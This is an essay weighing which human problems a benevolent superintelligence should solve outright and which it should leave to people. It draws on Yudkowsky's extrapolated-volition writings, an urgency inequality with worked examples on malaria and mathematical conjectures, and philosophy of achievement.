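# Which problems a restrained superintelligence should still solve outright

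## The question and where it came from

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every kind of problem. Suppose one exists, wishes people well, and could solve two problems now. The first is curing a child who is dying of leukaemia. The second is determining whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. Most researchers think the answer is no, but Maier (2026) notes in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that nobody has proved it in the 55 years since the question first appeared. Which of the two problems should the superintelligence solve?

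AI can now settle famous conjectures. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Researchers had regarded VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026).

Almost everyone would want a superintelligence to cure a child's cancer at once, and would think worse of it if it held back so that oncologists could find the cure themselves. It is less clear whether it should prove an open mathematical conjecture. Some mathematicians would presumably welcome the proof, while others have spent their careers looking for one and would feel a loss. Most human problems, such as ageing, loneliness, a failing marriage, a civil war or a town with no work, fall somewhere between these two cases.

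A restrained superintelligence is a benevolent one that could solve most human problems but deliberately leaves some of them, called reserved problems, to people. It solves a problem outright when it ends the problem itself, without waiting for people to do so. Training oncologists and then waiting for one of them to cure leukaemia would help, but it would not be solving leukaemia outright.

Almost all writers who favour restraint in a superintelligence also say that some problems should be ended at once, no matter who ends them. They therefore need to explain how to tell those problems from the ones a superintelligence should hold back from solving. Anyone who grants that some restraint may be worthwhile faces this question, which is separate from the older debate over whether good lives need hardship.

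### What Fred wants

Much of the vocabulary dates from 2004, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), tried to describe what a friendly superintelligence should be for. That June, the Foresight Institute (2004) carried his announcement of the essay, then titled *Collective Volition*. The version people now read, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), begins with a man called Fred and two boxes.

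Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but in a plain sense he wants box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition. Someone who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A has followed his instructions without helping him.

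Yudkowsky then lists what a helper could do instead. The helper could advise Fred to switch, let him look inside, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A. Or the helper could let Fred make his mistake, so that he chooses more carefully next time. This last option is a small example of restraint. The list doesn't rank the options, and knowing what Fred wants does not settle how much of the work to do for him.

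In real cases, working out what a person would want takes more than supplying one missing fact. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred actually hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. Extrapolated volition is therefore what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

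The essay proposes extrapolating everyone alive in this way, including how they would influence one another as they matured, and having the AI act where the results agree. Agreement depends on how strong and clear preferences are, as well as on how many people hold them, so a weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. Where the extrapolated wishes diverge, the AI should leave the options open and wait for people to decide. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on an online reference site, gives an example. Nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips (the field's stock example of an AI with a worthless goal), so the AI should prevent that, but it should not intervene in the choice of pizza toppings, because people might never agree on the best ones.

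Yudkowsky also proposed that preventing something should take less agreement than steering people towards a particular future. If humanity's distant descendants would very probably prize cheesecake for reasons that nobody alive could follow, that would be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but quite a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes they have. Before finishing the essay, he moved this rule out of the starting design and made it something humanity might choose to live under, because he worried that it would make later improvements too hard to agree on. The idea that blocking a terrible outcome requires less certainty than planning a good one still holds after that change.

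None of this yet distinguishes the case of the child from that of the conjecture. Agreement sorts wishes by how widely people share them, and people could share a wish to have a problem solved for them or a wish to solve it themselves. Extrapolated humanity might agree that it wants P versus NP settled tonight, or it might equally want mathematicians to settle it, however long they take.

### Emergency first aid

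Later writers on restraint can build on the essay's last answer, which responds to a technical question about how accurate the extrapolation would have to be. Yudkowsky distinguishes maximising, or looking for the best possible outcome, from satisficing, or accepting one that is good enough. He guesses that people would want the system to satisfice by applying "emergency first aid to human civilization" without doing humanity's work for it or deciding its future.

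Two points elsewhere in the essay support the guess. First, he expects that the more obvious a necessity is, the more likely people's extrapolated wishes are to converge on it, so a rough forecast of humanity's will is most trustworthy in emergencies. Second, a short list of emergency measures needs far less detail about individuals than a plan for everybody's life would.

First aid is an apt metaphor because someone who gives it treats the emergency and then hands the patient on, without making the patient's other decisions. But the metaphor doesn't specify which problems count as emergencies, and the answer that uses it doesn't list them. The rest of the essay offers some hints. Yudkowsky describes ageing and dying as a "background rule" of the present world and calls it the diametric opposite of what he would prefer. He also wants the machine to keep its reasoning to itself, because people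 "should invent our own philosophies" and would lose the ability if they could look up the answers. So death from old age looks like a candidate for first aid, and moral philosophy looks like a problem reserved for people. He illustrates the opposite failure, too much intervention, with Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect human life and prevent all pain and distress with no regard for liberty.

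The first-aid passage is Yudkowsky's speculation about what humanity would want, not part of the design. He deliberately keeps such speculation out of the starting procedure for finding out what humanity wants because, he writes, guesses add chances of error and rules built in at the start may be hard to remove. Similarly, he thinks humanity might well choose a bill of rights but programmers should not impose one. Four years later, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) described the future he personally hoped for, in which a superintelligence sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background and finally vanishes when nobody needs it. He immediately added that he was barred from programming in any such future.

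The guess therefore gets no support from the procedure and has to be argued for separately. Someone could accept extrapolated volition entirely and expect it to recommend solving everything, or almost nothing. Someone could also think the procedure hopeless and still find first aid the right ambition for a superintelligence. This second position has become easier to hold as confidence in the procedure has fallen. Arbital presents extrapolated volition as far too difficult a target for a first advanced AI, and in a note added there in 2023, Yudkowsky doubts that humans at their present level of intelligence should try to implement it at all.

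### Samantha Atkins's objection

The essay also includes an early protest from Samantha Atkins, a software engineer who had described her interest in AI as strong but lay in a job enquiry to a new AI company (Atkins 2001, *Re: Adaptive Intelligence Inc - Incubation*). In her question to Yudkowsky, she grants that saving humanity from itself would be wonderful, but she is troubled by where the rescue would come from. Whatever one calls the machine, she argues, it would be an "alien 'gift' to fix what humanity cannot", when humanity might have grown until it could take care of its own problems. She asks why people should not instead improve themselves, round after round, until they are equal to the task.

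Yudkowsky gives two replies. One is that the arrangement need not last. It would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", and he allows that there may be a better way. The other is that humanity would deserve credit for solving its own problems, if on a highly abstract level, because the programmers and donors are human and meant for many things to get fixed.

That second reply is too broad, because it would leave no problems to reserve for people. If building the machine makes every later fix a human achievement, then that includes a proof of P ≠ NP that it prints overnight and a marriage that it repairs by adjusting both spouses. Atkins's complaint was about people growing by dealing with their problems, and giving credit to a few engineers does not address it.

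Yudkowsky (2004) gives a subtler version in a mailing-list post from the same month, *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing*. He argues that the AI would treat its own decisions as an approximation of what extrapolated humankind would decide, not as a separate AI's attempt to satisfy an external volition, so in a sense humankind would be acting through it. But this extrapolated humankind is a forecast. No living person would have made the decision, and the essay concedes that the outcome might not match any individual's best judgement. Atkins cared about the years of reflection themselves, and a forecast of what I would do after them does not mean I have gone through them.

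The breathing space is the better answer because it accepts that the help comes from outside and limits what the help is for. Yudkowsky expects people to take over as they grow wiser, until they can decide by direct vote what extrapolation had decided for them. An intervention is then justified by leaving people able to grow. Curing the child plainly meets that test, since the child would otherwise die before growing up. Proving the conjecture for the mathematicians can't be justified this way, though there may be other reasons to do it. Atkins's alternative is self-improvement, but her question leaves out that this takes time and that people would keep dying in the meantime.

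### Two lists

The debate since then has worked with two rough lists, one of problems to leave to people and one of problems to solve for them. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, covers both in a short post, *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* He agrees with people who fear that a life without problems would be terrible. He guesses that a good future leaves people real decisions with real consequences, obstacles to overcome and chances to get things wrong. It probably also ends senseless death and no longer lets one lapse of judgement bring horrific and irreversible punishment.

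The problems that a restrained superintelligence might leave to humans fall into four groups. Intellectual problems include open conjectures and philosophical questions. Creative ones include how to finish a novel or what a new city should look like. Personal ones include what to do with one's life or how to mend a friendship. Social ones concern how people live together, such as how a town governs itself or how two communities with a bad history share a country.

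The candidates for removal are these:

- Agony is suffering so intense that the sufferer can attend to nothing else and would accept almost anything to end it.
- Involuntary death is death that the person who dies did not choose. It includes death from ageing.
- Catastrophe means an event that kills a large part of humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.
- Coercion is the use of force or threats to make people do what they would otherwise refuse to do.

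Domination is closely related to coercion. It means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if that power is never used. A slave with a kind master is still dominated on days when the master doesn't coerce him. The distinction is especially important here because a superintelligence could end every human threat and still hold this kind of power itself.

People seem to agree more readily about which problems to remove than about what should come afterwards. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host Spencer Greenberg remarked to the philosopher Nick Bostrom that everyone wants less illness and poverty, but that people disagree about what society should be like instead. This is an impression from conversation, not a survey finding, but it fits the asymmetry in the cheesecake example.

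Both lists hold only candidates, and many problems don't fit clearly on either. Famine kills, so it falls under removal. Ordinary poverty is harder to place because it shortens lives and exposes people to other people's power, but also depends on how a society chooses to divide its work and wealth. Heartbreak can come close to agony, yet few people would want a machine to abolish it. Sorting such cases takes a rule, and the proposed rules differ widely.

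One proposal uses urgency to separate the problems a superintelligence should solve from those it should leave to people. In *Higher Purpose*, Yudkowsky (2009) says the machine should fix a problem when having it fixed now matters more than having humans fix it. Another proposal sorts problems by kind. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky (2009) says that he would not care who cured cancer but does care who steers his life. A third proposal is a guaranteed minimum, under which a fixed set of evils is removed for everyone, whatever else is left to people. The remaining proposals reject the division between problems and would have the superintelligence solve everything, prevent only extinction, or let each person choose.

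## Solving what cannot wait for human effort

*Higher Purpose* is mainly about charity. Yudkowsky complains about the advice that unhappy people should adopt a cause to brighten their lives, much as they might buy new curtains. He thinks a real purpose starts when someone passes an old woman in the street, realises how many people die of old age every day, and sets out to do something about it. Only one sentence of the post gives the rule for a superintelligence, which is to fix any fixable problem when fixing it now matters more than people fixing it themselves. Yudkowsky describes this as the machine's purpose, "if not the actual decision criterion", so he doesn't claim that a machine could apply it as it stands.

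For any kind of problem, the urgency test compares the harm that builds up while people work on a solution with what they would lose if a machine solved it for them. By this test, the superintelligence should cure a child with leukaemia because the child would otherwise soon die, not because medicine is a different kind of problem from mathematics.

Later in the post, Yudkowsky mentions problems so urgent that it doesn't matter whether "a person or an unperson" solves them. He expects a good future to contain none, and says altruists may have to get used to that. This is a stronger idea than the urgency test, under which people's own effort can be worth a great deal and still be outweighed. For these problems, their effort counts for nothing, just as nobody considers how proud a trainee lifeguard would be to make the rescue when a child is drowning.

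### An inequality and three examples

Yudkowsky gives no formula. The following one is a new formalisation, not his, and it is deliberately simple:

> Solve the problem outright when L × T > V.

L is the loss per year while the problem remains unsolved, T is the number of years people would need to solve it, and V is the value of their solving it themselves. The formula assumes that the superintelligence would solve the problem instantly and as well as people would, and that the loss is the same every year. If the superintelligence needed S years, T − S would replace T. If the loss varied, one would add it up year by year. The formula also treats each problem separately, although much of the loss from a problem may come from other problems it causes.

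All three quantities need a common unit, such as a year of healthy life. In the examples, the death counts are official estimates and the waiting time for the conjecture comes from a published study. The other inputs are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works.

Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in CIDRAP's *WHO celebrates progress against malaria, but warns that hurdles remain*. About 95 per cent of those deaths were in Africa, where efforts to eliminate the disease by 2030 are off track, as allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* (2026) reports. If each death takes away 50 healthy years, and we ignore the suffering of those who fall ill and recover, the yearly loss, L, is 30.5 million healthy years. If people need another 20 years to end the disease, 610 million healthy years would be lost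 at that rate.

V, the value of humanity ending malaria by itself, should be set generously to avoid biasing the result. Suppose it is worth an extra week of healthy life to every person on Earth. For 8.2 billion people, that makes about 158 million healthy years. Even with V set that high, the superintelligence should end malaria.

History gives a rough idea of how long people take to settle a famous conjecture. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) collected 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, of which mathematicians had settled 60. The data roughly fitted a model in which an open conjecture has a 1 per cent chance of being settled each year, which makes the average wait 100 years. Hisano and Sornette attach strong warnings to this estimate. The number of mathematicians grew throughout the period, and conjectures that are settled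 quickly seldom become famous enough to be listed. Their model gave P versus NP a 41 per cent chance of being solved by 2024, and it is still open. The 100-year average also describes mathematicians working without AI that can prove theorems.

Suppose 10,000 mathematicians would each give up a day of healthy life per year to know the answer. L is then about 27 healthy years for each year of waiting, and the loss over a century is about 2,700. Suppose also that finding the proof themselves, including the work along the way, would be worth one healthy year to each of them. V is then 10,000 healthy years, which is more than the loss from waiting, so the superintelligence should leave the conjecture to them.

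The last example is a town of 2,000 people quarrelling over a piece of common land. The quarrel harms each of them as much as losing two healthy days a year would, through anger, legal bills and a field nobody can use. They would need five years to settle the dispute themselves. A settlement of their own would be worth two healthy weeks to each of them, because they would be more likely to keep to it and would know how to handle the next dispute.

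| Problem | Loss per year (L) | Years people would need (T) | Cost of waiting (L × T) | Value of doing it themselves (V) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 30.5 million | 20 | 610 million | 158 million | Solve outright |
| Famous conjecture | 27 | 100 | 2,700 | 10,000 | Leave to people |
| Quarrel over land | 11 | 5 | 55 | 77 | Leave to people |

*L, L × T and V are in years of healthy life.*

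A very small danger to life would change the last two verdicts. If the proof had a practical use that would save two lives a year, at 50 healthy years each, the loss from waiting would be about 12,700 and the superintelligence should publish it. A single killing during the town's five-year quarrel would add 50 to the loss from waiting, enough that the superintelligence should settle the quarrel too. Even without violence, it should do so if the town would need more than seven years.

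Death as a whole is by far the largest case. About 63 million people died in 2025, or roughly 173,000 a day, according to United Nations data in *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023). Many of them were old, but even if each lost only ten healthy years, a one-year delay in ending death would mean losing 630 million healthy years, or four weeks for every person alive.

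If the superintelligence could also stop ageing, an estimate of ten years lost per death is far too low. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates that people who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old would live for about 1,400 years on average. At 1,400 years per death, the deaths during one year's delay would add up to more than ten years of life for every person alive. Bostrom is asking when to launch a superintelligence, but the same lives are lost in a year of waiting if a superintelligence already exists and leaves the problem to people. The yearly loss is also growing, as the UN projects nearly 123 million deaths in 2100 (Statistics Times, 2025, *world death and birth rate*).

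### Impossible problems, hints and growing abilities

If people could never solve a problem, T has no limit, so the harm from waiting eventually exceeds any fixed V, however mild the problem is. Even a faint itch would qualify if no human medicine could ever cure it. A superintelligence that knew this would have no reason to wait, since people would keep suffering the itch and never find a cure themselves.

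There are two ways to resist this conclusion. One is to care less about the distant future. Bostrom's models include a 3 per cent annual discount, and at that rate a loss that recurs every year for ever adds up to only about 33 times one year's loss. If a problem were mild enough, that total would never justify having the superintelligence solve it. The other is to say that V isn't fixed, because people can enjoy working on a problem even when they fail to solve it. If each year of trying is worth more than the harm the problem does that year, they could reasonably keep trying for ever without success.

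A problem isn't more urgent just because it is old. Under the test, only the wait still to come matters, because acting now can't recover what people have already lost. In Hisano and Sornette's simplest model, the expected wait for a proof is always another 100 years, whether someone posed the conjecture last week or in 1850.

Yudkowsky's sentence covers only two options, an immediate fix and a fix by people's own efforts. A superintelligence could also give hints or teach, and this partial help can be better than either. Suppose it finds a survey showing the old boundary of the town's common land. The survey lets the town settle its quarrel in one year instead of five, but takes away a quarter of the value of settling it themselves. With this hint, the town loses 11 healthy years to further quarrelling and 19 to lost achievement, or 30 in all, compared with 55 if it is left alone and 77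 if a settlement is imposed.

Yudkowsky makes a similar suggestion in *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), a summary of his essays on what a good future would be like. He proposes nudging things until the mismatch between what men and women want from each other is solvable, rather than solving everything instantly. But he also warns that telling people truths they haven't yet worked out isn't always a kindness, and that an easy way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real even to people who refuse the easy way.

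How much a hint takes away from people therefore depends on which part of the work it replaces. The survey takes little away because the hard part for the town is getting people to live with a compromise, and the survey leaves that to them. But a hint about a conjecture could easily be the one idea that mathematicians had hoped to find. Teaching avoids some of this problem. Lessons in negotiation would shorten the next quarrel as well as this one, but they take time to work, and nobody should wait for them while people are dying.

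The verdicts also change as people's abilities change, so a superintelligence would have to keep repeating the test. A town that has settled one quarrel may need only a year to settle the next, and a problem that was worth solving for one generation may be worth leaving to their grandchildren. If people grow stronger over time, as *31 Laws of Fun* says they should, T falls and the superintelligence can leave them more problems to solve.

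The process can also run the other way. Suppose a superintelligence settles one dangerous dispute after another until nobody in the town has any practice at negotiating. The next dispute, even a harmless one, would take them 20 years to resolve, so under the test the superintelligence should settle that one as well. Each decision could be correct given the figures for that dispute, and the town would still end up unable to run itself. To prevent this, V has to include the skills people keep from solving a problem, as well as their satisfaction when they solve it.

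### A value without a unit

V has no agreed unit. The examples express it in healthy years only by assuming what people would trade for it. Two mathematicians could disagree by a factor of a hundred about the value of proving P ≠ NP without help, and it is hard to see what evidence would show that either was wrong. Someone who already wanted a particular verdict could choose a V that produced it.

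The best reply is to work backwards, calculating how much healthy life would be lost by waiting and asking whether V, the value of humanity solving the problem unaided, could plausibly be that high. This is enough because the test depends only on which side is larger. For malaria, the loss is 610 million healthy years, or 27 days for each person alive. Anyone who wants to leave malaria to human effort must believe that humanity ending it unaided is worth that much healthy life to everybody, including people who have never thought about the disease. I doubt many would accept that.

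Working backwards can't settle the quarrel over land, because 55 and 77 are both guesses and slightly different guesses would reverse the result. But if the two sides really are that close, a mistake would lose only 22 healthy years, or about four days for each resident. The hard cases are large problems where both sides are high and neither is known to within a factor of ten. A poor country's struggle to build a working state might be one. Many people die when it fails, but the country's people may care enormously about building the state themselves. In such cases, the urgency test shows which two things to compare but gives little help in comparing them.

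### Who pays for the delay

The inequality adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. Most of the people harmed by a delay in ending malaria would be in Africa, and those who died of it in the meantime would get nothing in return. The satisfaction of a human victory would go to researchers, donors and everyone else who lived to see it. Delay is also hardest on the old and the gravely ill, who, as Bostrom points out, are much closer to death.

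Suppose people were five years from ending malaria instead of 20. Waiting for them would then lose 152.5 million healthy years, just under the 158 million on the other side. By this test, the superintelligence should stand by while three million people died so that everybody else could have the equivalent of one good week. The arithmetic is correct, so the mistake must be in what the test adds together.

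One fix is prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the losses of the people who are worst off. Bostrom finds that such weighting makes it right to launch a superintelligence sooner. In the malaria case, any finite weight would shorten the permitted delay but not remove it. Even if a healthy year lost to malaria counted ten times as much as a year's worth of satisfaction, the superintelligence could still leave people to finish a job that would take them six months, during which about 300,000 people would die.

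A better repair is to count the value of an achievement only for people who are also harmed by waiting for it. A child who dies of malaria gains nothing when humans later end the disease, so nothing offsets that child's death. The case for letting the town settle its own quarrel mostly still holds, because the people who put up with the quarrel are also the people who would be proud of settling it. The same is true of leaving the conjecture to mathematicians, although some elderly ones will die without hearing the answer.

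A superintelligence can't step in whenever delay hurts someone, because almost any delay leaves somebody worse off and it could then reserve hardly anything for human effort. Suppose a town is quarrelling over a piece of land, and a family whose house stands on it can't sell or repair the house until the quarrel ends. The superintelligence might find that family another house and leave the rest of the quarrel to the town. Residents would still have to accept small losses, such as another year of tedious meetings, even if they don't care who settles the matter.

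That means deciding which losses nobody should have to bear for the sake of other people's achievements. Yudkowsky's idea that some problems are so urgent that it doesn't matter who solves them supports this approach, because it in effect sets V to zero for those problems. But the inequality can't identify which problems those are, so the objection succeeds against the urgency test in its plain form. The natural remedy is to add a list of protected interests, which is close to a guaranteed minimum.

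### Running out of people to rescue

Yudkowsky raises the worry that if a superintelligence ended every urgent problem, altruists would have nobody left to rescue. He says he would rather step in front of a train than ask for more victims to keep himself busy, and that an altruist's unhappiness is small compared with that of a mother watching her child die. But he takes the worry seriously, because having a purpose makes people happier and altruism is one of the things about humanity that he wants to save.

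In a comment under the post, Aleksei Riikonen suggests, half in jest, that egotists should collect "good guy points" now, because these will be the scarcest resource in a happy future. If he is right, the worry becomes more serious, because each rescue becomes more valuable as victims become fewer. If V included the value of rescuing, it would rise as the world improved, until the test required the superintelligence to keep the last few victims waiting for someone who wanted to save them.

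Another commenter, Z. M. Davis, answers by quoting *Border Guards* (Egan, 1999), a science fiction story in which people have escaped death by moving their minds into durable machines. Margit, who is more than 7,000 years old, remembers those who opposed the change. She and her friend Grace called them tragedians, because they mourned that the new age would have no martyrs or saints. Margit admits that there would never be another Gandhi or Mandela and that this was "a kind of loss". But she asks whether any great leader would have condemned humanity to endless misery to provide a setting for heroism. Some would have, she says, but "the down-trodden themselves had better things to do."

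She argues that fighting for a cause is noble only if winning it is noble too. The struggle against death was worthwhile because lives were at stake, so wanting it to continue after those lives are safe values the struggle above the lives it was meant to save.

Egan also takes the opposing view seriously. Grace helps create new universes for the deathless to live in and sees almost everything she had hoped for come true, but what remains seems trivial to her, and she takes her own life. Margit thinks Grace was wrong about the world and should have lived long enough to find that out. Still, a person like Grace would lose far more than a hobby if the emergencies ended, and Yudkowsky's reply about the grieving mother shows only that this loss is smaller than the alternative.

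A principle held by the philosopher Thomas Hurka seems to settle the comparison. According to a 2008 blog post called *simpler view*, Hurka holds that an attitude to something always has less value, good or bad, than the thing itself. Compassion for someone in pain is good, but never as good as the pain is bad. The blogger worries that this would make hours spent looking for the right present worth less than the pleasure it gives. A further difficulty for rescue is that a million people can feel compassion for one sufferer, and the principle as stated doesn't rule out that their combined compassion outweighs the suffering.

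It is safer to leave the value of having someone to rescue out of V altogether. A rescuer wants the victim to be safe, and a firefighter who hoped for more fires would want something else. The courage and skill people develop through a rescue might still count toward V, as long as they could develop them without a victim.

Yudkowsky expects altruism to find other objects, such as friends, family, truth, art and freedom. One commenter, haig, notes that altruists can add to people's happiness as well as prevent their suffering. Another, Abigail, enjoys serving others and would be content to entertain them if nobody were in danger, perhaps by singing something simple that gives one person a moment's pleasure. *Border Guards* gives an example of kindness that didn't require anyone to preserve death. Margit's friends can't undo her losses and have never known anything like them, but they ask to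 hear about her life and to stand beside her.

Margit also says that anyone who finds it better to travel than to arrive shouldn't start the voyage. That is fair to say to a rescuer, but it would be strange to say to the players in the story's opening scene, who run themselves to exhaustion trying to steer a wave into a goal. Although they care about the result while they play, none of them would want the city's computers to score for them.

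## Problems whose solving is the point

Some writers think a superintelligence should choose which problems to solve outright by whether people want to do the solving themselves, rather than by urgency. A mother whose child has malaria wants the child to be well and doesn't mind who does it, so on this view the superintelligence should end malaria. The players in Egan's wave game want to score the goal themselves, so it should hold back and let them play.

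*Free to Optimize* reaches this idea through the example of an AI that wants someone to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that they will earn $999,750 if left alone, so it gives them $250. Their work makes no difference to the total, even though they earned 99.975 per cent of it, because if they had been going to stay in bed, the AI would have predicted that and given them the whole million. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI with a fixed policy of giving them a million and letting them earn the rest would interfere less, although it would give 4,000 times as much. Every dollar they earned would then add to their total.

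People who want to steer their own lives care how the AI reached its decision because they want the outcome to depend on their choices. Yudkowsky contrasts this with curing cancer, where someone working on a cure wouldn't care whether they or the AI found it, as long as cancer ended up cured. He writes, "This isn't that kind of problem." These people also want their choices to matter in fact, not just to believe that they do, so a superintelligence can't satisfy them by secretly arranging their successes and letting them take the credit.

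Commenters on *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* make the same distinction. One separates problems people work on because they want the solution from those they work on for the sake or fun of the problem itself, and thinks no sane person would refuse to press a button that eliminated cancer forever. Another grants that the button would deprive a handful of researchers of a Nobel Prize and the satisfaction of finding the cure, but considers that loss acceptable.

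This rule avoids one bad result of the urgency test, which would leave malaria to people if they were close enough to ending it. Under the new rule, the superintelligence would end malaria at once, however close people were, because they want the solution. The rule also protects people who are slow to choose. Someone who spends ten unhappy years deciding what to do with their life loses a lot by waiting, and a superintelligence could pick a career for them immediately. The rule would still leave the decision to them, because they want to make it themselves.

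### Why solving could be worth something

The rule only makes sense if solving a problem has some value apart from the solution. Gwen Bradford's book *Achievement* (2015), whose theory she summarises in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), tries to explain that value. She defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. Climbing to the summit of Everest is an achievement, but reaching it by helicopter isn't. Tying shoelaces isn't an achievement for most people, but it is for a man with one arm. The competence requirement excludes people who reach a goal without understanding what they are doing, but it allows for luck, so developing penicillin still counts.

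An achievement can be valuable even if its product is worthless. Being on top of a mountain has no value in itself, and Bradford argues that the climb is valuable because it exercises two human capacities, reason and the will. Competence requires reason, and doing anything difficult requires the will. A superintelligence that delivers only the product is like a helicopter to the summit, because people get the result without exercising either capacity.

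This explains how getting an answer without effort can be a loss, but it doesn't sort problems into two kinds. Curing cancer is difficult, so it is also a great achievement. It differs from climbing Everest in how much the product is worth relative to the process, which is a matter of degree, and weighing the two leads back to the urgency test. Bradford says that more pressing things often outweigh achievement. Sorting by kind adds something new only where the process is part of the product, so that nobody could deliver one without the other. That may be true of friendship, but a vaccine works no matter who made it.

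In *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2018), Sukaina Hirji objects that Bradford makes too much depend on effort. Her main example, adapted from Virginia Woolf, is a brother and sister in Elizabethan England who are equally gifted poets. William goes to school and then to London, where he writes classics. Judith's family keeps her busy with chores and forces her to marry, and she writes middling sonnets on scraps of paper. If Judith struggled harder, her achievement has more essential value, in Bradford's sense, than William's, and more than the better poems she would have written in an easier life.

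Bradford can reply that the quality of William's poems adds another kind of value, and that Judith needed remarkable determination to write anything at all. Both points are fair, but Judith still never became the poet she could have been. Hirji also describes a violinist who, after months of practice, plays a very difficult piece easily and is proud of how easy it has become. She concludes that an achievement is a competent process that tests the limit of some human capacity, whether that is the will or a creative or musical capacity.

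On Bradford's theory, freeing Judith from her chores could reduce the essential value of what she achieves. But Hirji separates the difficulty that belongs to writing, such as getting a line right, from the difficulty that gets in its way. A restrained superintelligence could therefore do the chores, prevent the marriage and leave the sonnets to Judith. Hirji's distinction is the better guide because it lets a superintelligence take over part of a problem without spoiling the rest.

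### Answers and understanding

If a superintelligence published a proof of a famous conjecture, mathematicians would have the answer but wouldn't yet understand it, and nobody else could understand it for them. The philosopher Harvey Lederman (2025), in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, thinks that some truths, such as mathematical ones, are good for people to understand even if something else discovered them first. He expects part of philosophy to survive in the same way. A machine might find all the new arguments, but people would still need to weigh them and make up their own minds.

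A teacher who sets an essay on Hume wants the student to do the work of writing it, and doesn't need another essay on Hume. Herzog (2026) notes in *The text is not the product* that academics often assume their job is to produce texts, and credits generative AI with forcing them to reconsider.

The published proof does take away the chance to find it. Lederman grew up believing that discoveries were among the great prizes of life, but he has come to doubt that discovery matters in itself. If an alien turned out to have discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, he says, nobody would think Fleming's life was any worse, because Fleming still relieved so much human suffering.

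The example shows that being first matters little, but not that finding things out matters little, because the alien never told Fleming anything and he still had to find penicillin himself. A superintelligence that found the proof and kept it private would likewise only stop mathematicians from being first. If it published the proof, it would also take away their chance to find it themselves.

A superintelligence that left a proof for mathematicians to find would have to admit that it already had one, because people want to know what they are really doing. Some might then lose heart. The Go champion Lee Sedol, who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016, retired three years later, explaining that "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". Brett Karlan's *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence* argues that such despair is mostly misplaced, since a fighter jet's speed doesn't diminish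 the achievement of the fastest human sprinter. That is some comfort to mathematicians who enjoy the work, but less to those who hoped to contribute new knowledge.

### Whose novel is it?

If a novelist is stuck on the last chapter, a superintelligence might be able to write a better one than the novelist ever will. Readers would gain from that, but the novelist would not have finished the book themselves.

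Restraint requires a superintelligence to withhold less with novels than with conjectures. Once somebody has published a proof, nobody else can be the first to find it, but a superintelligence can give readers a million novels and still leave a novelist to write the last chapter of her own. Jason Polak, a commenter on Lederman's essay, says that people enjoy watching a human being jump, but with art they are interested in the final product. If he is right, novelists would lose their readers even though they could still write their own books. Lederman replies that people might come to value art for different reasons than they do now.

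Help can also gradually erode authorship. Lederman recalls that handwriting was once part of a person's style, and he fears that people will lose their voice when machines help with everything they write. Under Hirji's distinction, the superintelligence could give the novelist free time, a quiet room and the facts about Victorian sewers, but leave the novelist to write the sentences.

### Can anyone else mend a friendship?

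Two friends have fallen out over a debt. A superintelligence could pay the money back, explain to each what the other had been thinking and find a good moment for them to talk. But the friendship recovers only if they forgive each other. If it altered their brains so that neither minded any more, they would get on well without having forgiven each other.

It isn't clear what solving grief would mean. A treatment might remove the pain, but the pain comes from loving someone who has died, and few mourners want to stop loving them. Mourners also have to work out for themselves how to live without that person, though someone else can cook the meals and deal with the bank.

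Kieran Setiya's *The Midlife Crisis* (2014) helps explain why these problems resist outside solutions. It distinguishes ends that people can complete, such as writing a book, from inexhaustible ones, which Setiya calls atelic. A post about his essay, *The Meaning of Life; or, How to Avoid the Midlife Crisis*, quotes his remark that pursuing a goal is like trying "to make friends for the sake of saying goodbye". Although a superintelligence can complete a project for someone, it can't complete their friendship, because a friendship has no finished state.

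Caring for children falls in between. Lederman discusses Bostrom's suggestion that loving parents might hand even child-rearing to a robot that never loses its temper, because keeping the job would be selfish. He replies that many of a child's needs are small, and that the good of people helping one another might outweigh the harm of their doing it less well than the robot. His reply is convincing for bedtime stories, but much less so for a baby with a dangerous fever.

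Lederman also thinks no machine can take over the job of becoming oneself. The $250 example suggests that one could. An AI that could predict someone in detail might arrange their schooling, friends and setbacks to produce a character it had chosen, and they might never notice. People keep this job only if the superintelligence neither steers them nor solves their problems for them.

### Agreements that have to be made

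A superintelligence could write a town an excellent charter overnight. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that perfect execution solves the problem of how to reach a goal, but doesn't settle which goals are worth pursuing or whether a decision has standing. The charter might make every resident richer and still lack legitimacy. If the residents never agreed to it, they haven't promised each other to keep it and have no particular reason to accept its authority.

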